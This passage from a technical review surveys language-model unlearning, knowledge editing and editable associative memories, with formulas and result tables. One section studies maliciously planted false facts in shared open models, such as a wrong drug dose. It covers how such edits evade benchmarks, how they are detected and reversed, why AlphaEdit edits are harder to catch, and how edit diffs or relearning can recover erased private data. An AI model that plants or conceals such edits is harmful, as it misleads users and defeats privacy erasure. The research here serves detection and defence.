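The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classes model editing as suppressing behaviour, which is weaker than true forgetting. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) uses the term "superficial editing" for edits that pass the usual tests but still let certain prompts bring back the old answer.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, provide the most direct evidence that the old fact survives an edit. They trained a single mask on 3,000 CounterFact edits to make the model prefer the original objects again. The mask sets a small share of an edited matrix's weights to zero, usually 10% or less. Across GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5, it restored the preference for the original object in 68% to 82% of ROME edits and 70% to 78% of MEMIT edits that it had not been trained on.

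Holmov and colleagues think that edits work by producing a stronger signal than the old fact does. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution to the answer 35 times as large as before, and attention in later layers picked up this signal far more strongly than usual. Later MLP layers behaved much as they had before the edit. ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38% when the mask was active during editing, so most edits seem to depend on these shared weights.

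The experiment shows that an edited model can still produce the old answer, but that answer may come from other layers rather than the edited matrix, as Hase and colleagues' explanation of editing suggests. The test edits also came from the same ten relations as the training edits, so the mask may work less well on other kinds of fact.

Other unlearning methods, many of which train the model to avoid certain answers, have similar problems. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues mathematically that the final step, which turns internal vectors into words, can hide a fact almost completely while earlier layers still contain it. This hidden knowledge can also resurface by accident, as *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that further training on harmless data tends to bring forgotten content back. Ideally, the same training would not produce that content in a model that had never learned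 it.

Even a fact that is truly gone may be easy to work out from others the model still has. Suppose a model no longer links the Space Needle to Seattle but still stores that the tower was built for the 1962 World's Fair and that the fair took place in Seattle. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) therefore looks for chains of related facts that lead back to the erased one and removes enough of those facts to break every chain, including some that nobody asked to have erased.

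It can be hard even to say what a model should forget. Someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song doesn't know which of the many training documents contain or quote it. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) found in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that the choice of documents affects both what a model can unlearn and what else it loses.

### Removing memorised text in bulk

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) removes memorised text without a list of what to forget. The method uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the model's predictions get worse when its weights move in a given direction. Each memorised passage is very sensitive to changes in a few directions, but these differ between passages, so they look almost flat when curvature is averaged over many texts. Directions shared by many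 texts remain curved, so removing the flat ones should mostly affect memorised material.

For a weight matrix $M$, the method uses the same two covariance matrices as CrispEdit, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. With $q_j$ and $\mu_j$ for the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the input matrix, and $p_i$ and $\lambda_i$ for those of the gradient matrix, any $M$ can be written as

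$$M = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,p_i q_j^T, \qquad a_{ij} = p_i^T M q_j.$$

The curvature along each term is approximately $\lambda_i \mu_j$. Merullo and colleagues kept the terms with the highest curvature, enough to account for 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They did this in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data is public. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept on various kinds of task.

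| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering questions with the source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The change reduced the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model completed word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous quotations, the rate fell to 16.1%. A competing method, which needs examples of the text to be forgotten, left 60% of the quotations intact. Ordinary text became somewhat harder to predict, with perplexity rising from 19.0 to 22.8.

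The arithmetic errors can be limited to a single step. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before and arrived at 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised such sums or needs rarely used directions to calculate precisely.

Accuracy fell far more on rare facts than on common ones. It dropped by 78% for the chief executives of companies but hardly changed for the largest cities of countries. This fits the idea that a rare fact depends on directions that few other inputs use. ROME also gives more weight to such directions when it writes a new fact. But the evidence is indirect, because Merullo and colleagues changed only the matrices that feed the nonlinearity, not the output matrix. Their method also can't target a particular fact, so it is better suited to preventing a model from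 reciting copyrighted text than to deleting one person's phone number.

### Detecting and reversing a planted fact

Incomplete erasure helps anyone who wants to undo an edit. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) points out that anyone can alter an open model and upload it to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, without any check. A single ROME edit usually barely affects benchmark scores, so ordinary tests would not reveal one planted falsehood, such as a wrong drug dose.

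Someone who has the original weights can undo an edit by restoring them. But if whoever uploaded the edited model also fine-tuned it for some useful purpose, restoring the original weights would undo that work too.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, reverse edits using only the edited weights. They split the edited matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by size:

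$$W' = \sum_i \sigma_i\,x_i y_i^T, \qquad \sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$$

The singular value decomposition splits the edited weight matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. A ROME edit also has rank one and is often large, so it should show up among the first pieces. In GPT-2 XL, the first piece had nearly the same direction as the edit (cosine 0.98). In Llama-3-8B, the edit was spread over several pieces. To undo the edit, Youssef and colleagues delete the largest pieces and keep the rest.

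The table shows how often the model's next token then matched that of the unedited model.

| Editor | Model | One edit | 1,000 edits in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 94% | – |
| ROME | GPT-J | 80% | – |
| ROME | Llama-3-8B | 80% | – |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | – |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 75% | 67% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 47% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 81% | 81% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B | 64% | 63% |

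Deleting 15 or fewer pieces was enough to reverse ROME's edits. AlphaEdit's changes are much less prominent, and reversing a single edit to Llama-3-8B required deleting 2,162 pieces. Deleting pieces is better at removing the planted answer than at restoring the old one. When it was used on ROME edits to Llama-3-8B, the planted answer survived in only 6% of cases.

These rates are somewhat optimistic because they use the number of deleted pieces that worked best for each model, and a defender who doesn't know the original answers couldn't find that number in this way. A matching next token also doesn't always mean the fact is back. For example, when asked where the musician Bruce Fairbairn died, both the original Qwen model and the repaired one began with "the age of" rather than a place.

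*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes weight edits as difficult to revert without the original model. Youssef and colleagues' results show that this overstates the difficulty for ROME on the models they tested. The description is more accurate for MEMIT on Qwen, where about half of the original answers didn't come back.

A defender also has to detect that a model has been edited. Models tend to assign unusually high probabilities to edited facts, and *Has this Fact been Edited?* shows that a simple classifier can use these probabilities, together with the model's internal vectors, to separate edited facts from unedited ones. *Position* (2025) notes that such classifiers need a list of facts to check, and the 2026 benchmark found that they don't work well on editing methods they weren't trained on.

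Youssef and colleagues need no list, because they train part of the model to name the planted object from the edited matrix alone. This worked for 91% to 99% of ROME edits, depending on the model, but for fewer than 3% of AlphaEdit edits, so an attacker who used AlphaEdit would be much harder to catch.

The same tools that correct a planted falsehood by restoring a model's old answer can also restore a phone number that someone erased to protect privacy. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also shows that anyone with the model's weights from before and after an edit can use the difference to identify whose information the edit was meant to erase.

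## Models that keep facts in an explicit associative memory

Erasing a fact from a trained layer is hard largely because nobody has a record of what training stored there. Some researchers avoid this problem by giving the model a memory that they fill themselves. Because they know every entry, they can add or remove one without guessing what else the memory holds.

### A language model made of outer products

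MeMo, a small language model by Zanzotto and colleagues, consists of correlation matrix memories and uses no gradient descent. Each key is a sequence of tokens, and its value is the next token.

Every token has a fixed vector $x$ of $d$ random numbers. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, and the number that fit at a given tolerance grows exponentially with $d$, so a large vocabulary causes little accidental overlap. To turn $h$ tokens into a key, a random matrix $R$ shrinks each token's vector to $d/h$ numbers, and MeMo joins the results end to end:

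$$k = (Rx_1,\; Rx_2,\; \dots,\; Rx_h), \qquad k^T k' \approx \frac{\text{positions with the same token}}{h}.$$

MeMo scores every token against the recalled vector. A token's score is roughly the number of times it followed the input sequence in the stored text, with partial matches counting as fractions. In the earlier example, the stored sentence was "He enrolled in the mathematics and physics teaching diploma program". The input "in the mathematics or" recalled "physics" at weight 0.75 because it matched "in the mathematics and" in three of four positions.

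These fractions can add up to a wrong answer. Suppose five other stored sequences match "He enrolled in the" only in their fourth word, "the", and all continue with "city". "City" then scores 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, while "mathematics", which follows the exact match, scores only 1. Ordinary text would produce many partial matches like these because a few words are very common.

Longer keys would leave too few numbers per token to tell tokens apart, so MeMo uses layers to cover more context. Suppose the model has three layers and two tokens per key, and the text is 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9. The first layer stores a new vector, or code, for each of the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The second layer treats these codes as its tokens and combines them into 1–4 and 5–8, which the third layer combines into 1–8. An output matrix links each of these sequences to the token after it. The token 9 follows 7–8, 5–8 and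 1–8, so recall returns it with weight 3. With $h$ tokens per key and $l$ layers, the model can use up to $h^l$ tokens of context, which is 8 here and would be 64 with four tokens per key and the same three layers.

Zanzotto and colleagues first tested a single matrix on random sequences drawn from 100,000 symbols. They added sequences in batches of 1,000 and counted how many the matrix could hold while average accuracy on the first and latest batches stayed above 90%. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of matrix entries and didn't depend on sequence length. The theory of top-1 retrieval predicts this, because the logarithm in its capacity formula comes from the number of competing answers, which was fixed in this test.

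The second test used random texts with "decoys", which are repeated runs of four tokens whose continuation depends on what came before them. A single layer with four-token keys can't tell these cases apart. With 20 decoys, two or three layers recalled more than 96% of at least 250,000 sequences. With 40 decoys, the model needed three layers to stay above 88%.

These results show that MeMo can memorise, but not that it works as a language model. All the test texts consisted of random symbols, which largely avoids the problem with common words. Zanzotto and colleagues couldn't run the standard evaluations because their software wasn't compatible with the usual tools. They report no results on predicting ordinary text, answering questions or writing sentences.

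### Forgetting a text and replacing a fact

To forget a sequence, MeMo subtracts the outer products that it added to the output matrix. The exact keys and values don't need to be stored, because they can be recomputed from the text and the random vectors.

Zanzotto and colleagues describe how MeMo can forget a sequence, but they don't test it. Forgetting changes only the output matrix, so the lower layers still contain their codes for the sequence. Before MeMo stores a code, it checks whether the sequence already has one, and the same check would still detect a forgotten sequence. Someone with access to the matrices could therefore probably find out whether the model had ever memorised a particular phone number.

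A fact can also stay in memory after a text that states it is removed. "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's best-known tower is the Space Needle" have different keys, so removing the first leaves the second in place. To remove the fact, an operator would have to find and subtract every sentence that gives the tower's location.

Li (2026), in *Towards Version-aware Operations and Transaction Memories for Multi-layer MeMo*, proposes a way to manage such changes. One example updates the continuation of "Pluto is a" from "planet" to "dwarf planet". MeMo stores one next token at a time, so the update takes three steps in a fixed order:

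1. Forget "planet" after "Pluto is a".
2. Memorise "dwarf" after "Pluto is a".
3. Memorise "planet" after "Pluto is a dwarf".

The system undoes the update by running the steps in reverse order and swapping memorising with forgetting. This works directly for the most recent change. If later changes depend on the one being undone, the system has to replay an exact log instead. Li also wants to keep old facts under keys that name a version, so that a user could still retrieve the model's answer from before the update.

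Overlap between keys could make this last idea fail. Li writes such a key as six tokens: the word VERSION and its number, the word SUBJECT and its name, and the word RELATION and its name. After one update, the memory holds the old value under version 1 and the new value under both version 2 and "latest". A query for version 1 matches its own key in all six positions and the other two keys in five. In a single-layer memory, the old value would score 1 and the new value 5/6 + 5/6 = 1.67, so the query would return the new value. Li's proposal uses several layers, which might help, but the paper contains no experiments.

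### Attaching a memory to a frozen model

TANSAR, by Abdulla and colleagues, is meant to add an editable memory to an existing language model without changing the model's weights. Its keys come from a sentence encoder, a separate network that gives similar sentences similar vectors. For example, the key for the Eiffel Tower's location is the encoding of "The Eiffel Tower is located in". Each value is the vector that the language model uses to score the first token of the answer. A trained linear map turns the language model's internal state into a query.

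Suppose an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris and a user asks which country the tower is in. TANSAR answers in four steps, using a graph that links one fact to another whenever the object of the first is the subject of the second. In this graph, "the Space Needle is in Paris" leads to "Paris is in France".

1. It finds the stored facts whose keys best match the query and follows the links from them, which produces several candidate paths.
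2. It discards every path that breaks a rule. Each edit adds a rule that the old fact is false, so the path through Seattle is ruled out.
3. It ranks the remaining paths by how strongly their facts are connected to each other and to the query.
4. It adds the values on the best path to the residual stream, in place of one MLP layer's output. If no path survives, or no single fact stands out clearly enough, it adds nothing and the model answers as usual.

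Abdulla and colleagues tested this on a made-up graph with about 3,000 facts and 450 edits. Each of the 450 questions took two to four steps to answer, and about 45% of them involved an edit. They also ran a modern Hopfield memory on the same keys, which stores each key-value pair separately and weights the values by a softmax over the key overlaps, so the best matches get the most weight.

| System | Correct answers | Answers that contradict an edit |
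|---|---|---|
| TANSAR | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| TANSAR without the rules | 74.9% | 25.1% |
| Whole matrix read at once | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Hopfield memory, old facts kept | 76–78% | 22–24% |
| Hopfield memory, old facts deleted | 100% | 0% |

The rules account for the drop in contradictions from 25.1% to 0.5%. The old and new facts have nearly the same key, so no measure of similarity can distinguish the current fact from the outdated one. The Hopfield results show that deleting the old facts works at least as well as writing rules against them. Abdulla and colleagues therefore credit the improvement to keeping track of edits, and don't claim that TANSAR retrieves facts better than a Hopfield memory.

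The third row shows that reading the whole correlation matrix gave almost no correct answers. In the simulations described earlier, a matrix of the same width still returned the right value for more than 99% of its keys when it held 4,096 pairs. In this test, by contrast, the queries were noisy, related entities had similar vectors, and an early mistake spoiled the later steps. TANSAR succeeds because it selects a few facts first and adds up only their values. Its published procedure selects them from a list of stored pairs and never reads the full matrix.

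With 20,000 facts stored, adding a fact took 13.6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and updating the full matrix accounted for 13.4 of those. Deleting a fact took 16.3 milliseconds. Deletion also removes the fact's links and rules, which restores the exact state before the edit.

The test did not use a language model. When TANSAR returned no answer, the answer came from a table of the old facts, which caused all the remaining contradictions. The linear map that produces queries was also tested only on simulated internal states. Abdulla and colleagues also note that the system misses aliases because it matches names exactly, that its rules cover only specific facts rather than general statements, and that it chooses a path once and can't revise it while the model generates text.

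The check on whether one fact stands out is cautious. In a separate simulation with 5,000 queries, half of them about facts that weren't stored, the memory answered 16.8%, all correctly. Without the check, about 34% of its answers would have been right, so the check withheld roughly half of the correct answers.

### Replacing the whole layer

Garcia and colleagues tested the whole-layer replacement mentioned earlier, which they call MLP swapping, in a one-layer transformer. They trained an MLP on a list of facts, froze it, and trained the rest of the model around it, so that a new MLP could later replace it without changing anything else.

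The experiment used 16,384 pairs of books and authors, with each title and each name as a single token. A second, much smaller component learned the wording of the sentences, so the MLP could specialise in facts. When the MLP was trained only to rank the right author first, it was perfectly accurate on its own, but the complete model reached only about 90% accuracy. Training the MLP to reproduce each author's full vector solved this.

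The table shows the results after a tenth of the books got new authors. The last column is the perplexity on words other than author names, relative to the unedited model.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Score | Perplexity elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP swapping | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.02 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.766 | 0.550 | 1.01 |
| MEMIT | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 1.00 |
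| ROME | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 2.41 |

An earlier version of the method by Dugan and colleagues had already doubled the score of the other editors at this number of edits.

The test is unusually hard for those editors. A tenth of the facts is 1,638 edits, but the edited matrix has only 512 key dimensions, so it can't store them all exactly. GPT-J has 16,384 key dimensions in each layer, and MEMIT spread its 10,000 edits over six layers. AlphaEdit scored 0.924 in the same small model when it made only 328 edits. A second experiment used a layer twice as wide, which the researchers constructed rather than trained. The best of the other editors reached 0.847 there, even with 1,638 edits.

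Swapping also uses information the other methods don't have, because it trains on the complete list of facts for every change. This suits a layer designed to be replaced but not a pretrained one.

### How the stores compare

Several other systems keep edits outside the original weights without a correlation matrix. Abdulla and colleagues compare the designs of some of them. GRACE, from 2023, keeps a codebook of separate entries and trains each value by gradient descent. WISE, from 2024, trains a side memory in several parts and merges the parts, so a single edit no longer has its own term. Larimar, also from 2024, updates an external memory in one step but can't trace an answer to a particular edit.

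A trainable memory layer is a part of the network that holds a large table of keys and values learned during ordinary training. For each token, the layer reads only the few entries whose keys match it best. The entries are separate, but nobody has labelled them with the facts they hold.

In *Attention Is Not Retention*, Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026) propose storing facts as plain records, which they call Knowledge Objects. The subject and relation together determine a record's address, as in a conventional database. A new value replaces the old one at the same address, and the system can keep earlier values as a dated history.

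| Store | Adding a fact | Removing it | Tracing an answer to it | Finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeMo | add outer products | subtract them | possible with the stored texts at hand | same tokens in the same positions |
| TANSAR | add a pair, its links and its rules | undo all of these together | exact share for each fact on the path | similar sentences, then rules |
| MLP swapping | train a new layer on the full list | the same | not possible inside the layer | attention supplies the key |
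| GRACE | train one entry | delete the entry | shows which entry it used | nearest key in the codebook |
| WISE | train the side memory | no separate term to remove | not possible | a router chooses the memory |
| Larimar | one-step update | another update | not possible for single edits | an encoded query |
| Trainable memory layer | further training | further training | shows entries, but not their facts | trained keys |
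| Knowledge Objects | write a record | delete the record | the record itself | exact address or similar sentences |

Facts are easy to remove and trace when the store keeps entries separate and people know what each one holds. Finding the right fact is a problem for all of these stores. In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, the two editors that added new components to the model did far worse than ROME or MEMIT.

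### Keys that generalise also interfere

MeMo's random vectors keep different words apart, but they also make synonyms as unrelated as any other two words. A sentence encoder gives paraphrases similar vectors, but it does the same for different facts that merely sound alike. Zahn and colleagues argue that a shared memory is therefore unsuitable for facts written while a model is in use. Such a memory needs orthogonal keys, but training puts related sentences close together, so useful sentence vectors can't be orthogonal. The argument doesn't apply to facts that a model learns slowly in pretraining.

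They tested it with a plain outer-product memory in which older entries fade slightly with each write. The keys had 384 dimensions. Because all the facts had the form "What is the [attribute] of [entity]?", the keys had an average cosine similarity of about 0.7.

| Facts stored | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 75 | 1.3% |

Accuracy still fell to half at around 20 facts when the facts were more varied, with an average cosine similarity of 0.34. Measurements of the same property in different wines had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and when the memory held ten of these facts, it recalled only 13.3% of them.

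A closer look at the algebra suggests a simpler cause than a geometric limit on memory. If every pair of keys has an overlap of 0.7, the memory returns

$$Wk_j = 0.3\,v_j + 0.7 \sum_i v_i.$$

The sum is the same for every query. It doesn't favour any answer if the values are orthogonal, but here they were sentence vectors too and probably resembled each other. The memory then returns the same value, the one closest to the sum, for nearly every question and is right about once. One correct answer out of 20 is 5%, and one out of 75 is 1.3%, as in the table.

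Subtracting the average key before storing anything, as TANSAR does, would remove most of this shared part. A least-squares memory would recall all 75 facts exactly if their keys are linearly independent, which is likely for 75 different sentences in 384 dimensions. Zahn and colleagues' claim that no increase in capacity can overcome the interference is therefore too strong. Their experiment shows that the plain sum is a poor way to store similar keys.

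Better methods of writing to memory also help when the memory changes while the model runs. *Memory by Design* (2026) stored six key-value pairs, two of which had nearly identical keys (cosine similarity 0.98). It then wrote to one of these two keys ten times, and afterward to the other ten times. The second round of writes damaged the first pair least in the memory that tracked the full covariance of the keys. ROME also uses the key covariance to limit damage to other stored pairs when it edits a trained layer.

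As with any least-squares correction, separating keys this similar makes recall more sensitive to errors in the query. At a cosine of 0.98, an error can change the strength of a recalled value by up to five times the error's length. Paraphrasing a question introduces this kind of error. Zahn and colleagues are right that if a reworded question about one wine moves the query further than the distance to the next wine's key, no way of writing to the memory can recover the right answer.

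Matching a question to the right fact can fail even when a store keeps its facts separate. Zahn and colleagues stored 16,309 Wikipedia facts as separate records and searched them with ordinary-language questions. The best match was the right record in 45.7% of cases when the records contained only subject, relation and object, and in 4.1% when they contained the original sentences. Among 10,000 wine measurements, the same kind of search found 28%. These tests had no crosstalk between facts, so every failure came from matching the question to a fact.

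In the Wikipedia test, a Hopfield memory found almost nothing, which Zahn and colleagues attribute to interference between stored patterns. The softmax setting may explain much of this, because they multiplied cosines by at most 8. With a multiplier of 8, a fact with a cosine of 0.8 to the question gets about 270 times the weight of a fact with a cosine of 0.1, but more than 16,000 of these weaker matches would together outweigh the stronger one 60 to 1. A much larger multiplier would make the memory pick the single best match, as the search through separate records does.

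Looking up a record by its exact address was always correct, however many facts were stored. But this requires turning the user's question into that address. When Zahn and colleagues asked language models to extract facts one at a time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the expected name for the relation in 70% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 60%. One model wrote "was_born_in" instead of "birth_place", so a search for "birth_place" would miss that fact. A fixed list of permitted names prevents this, but only for relations the designers anticipated.
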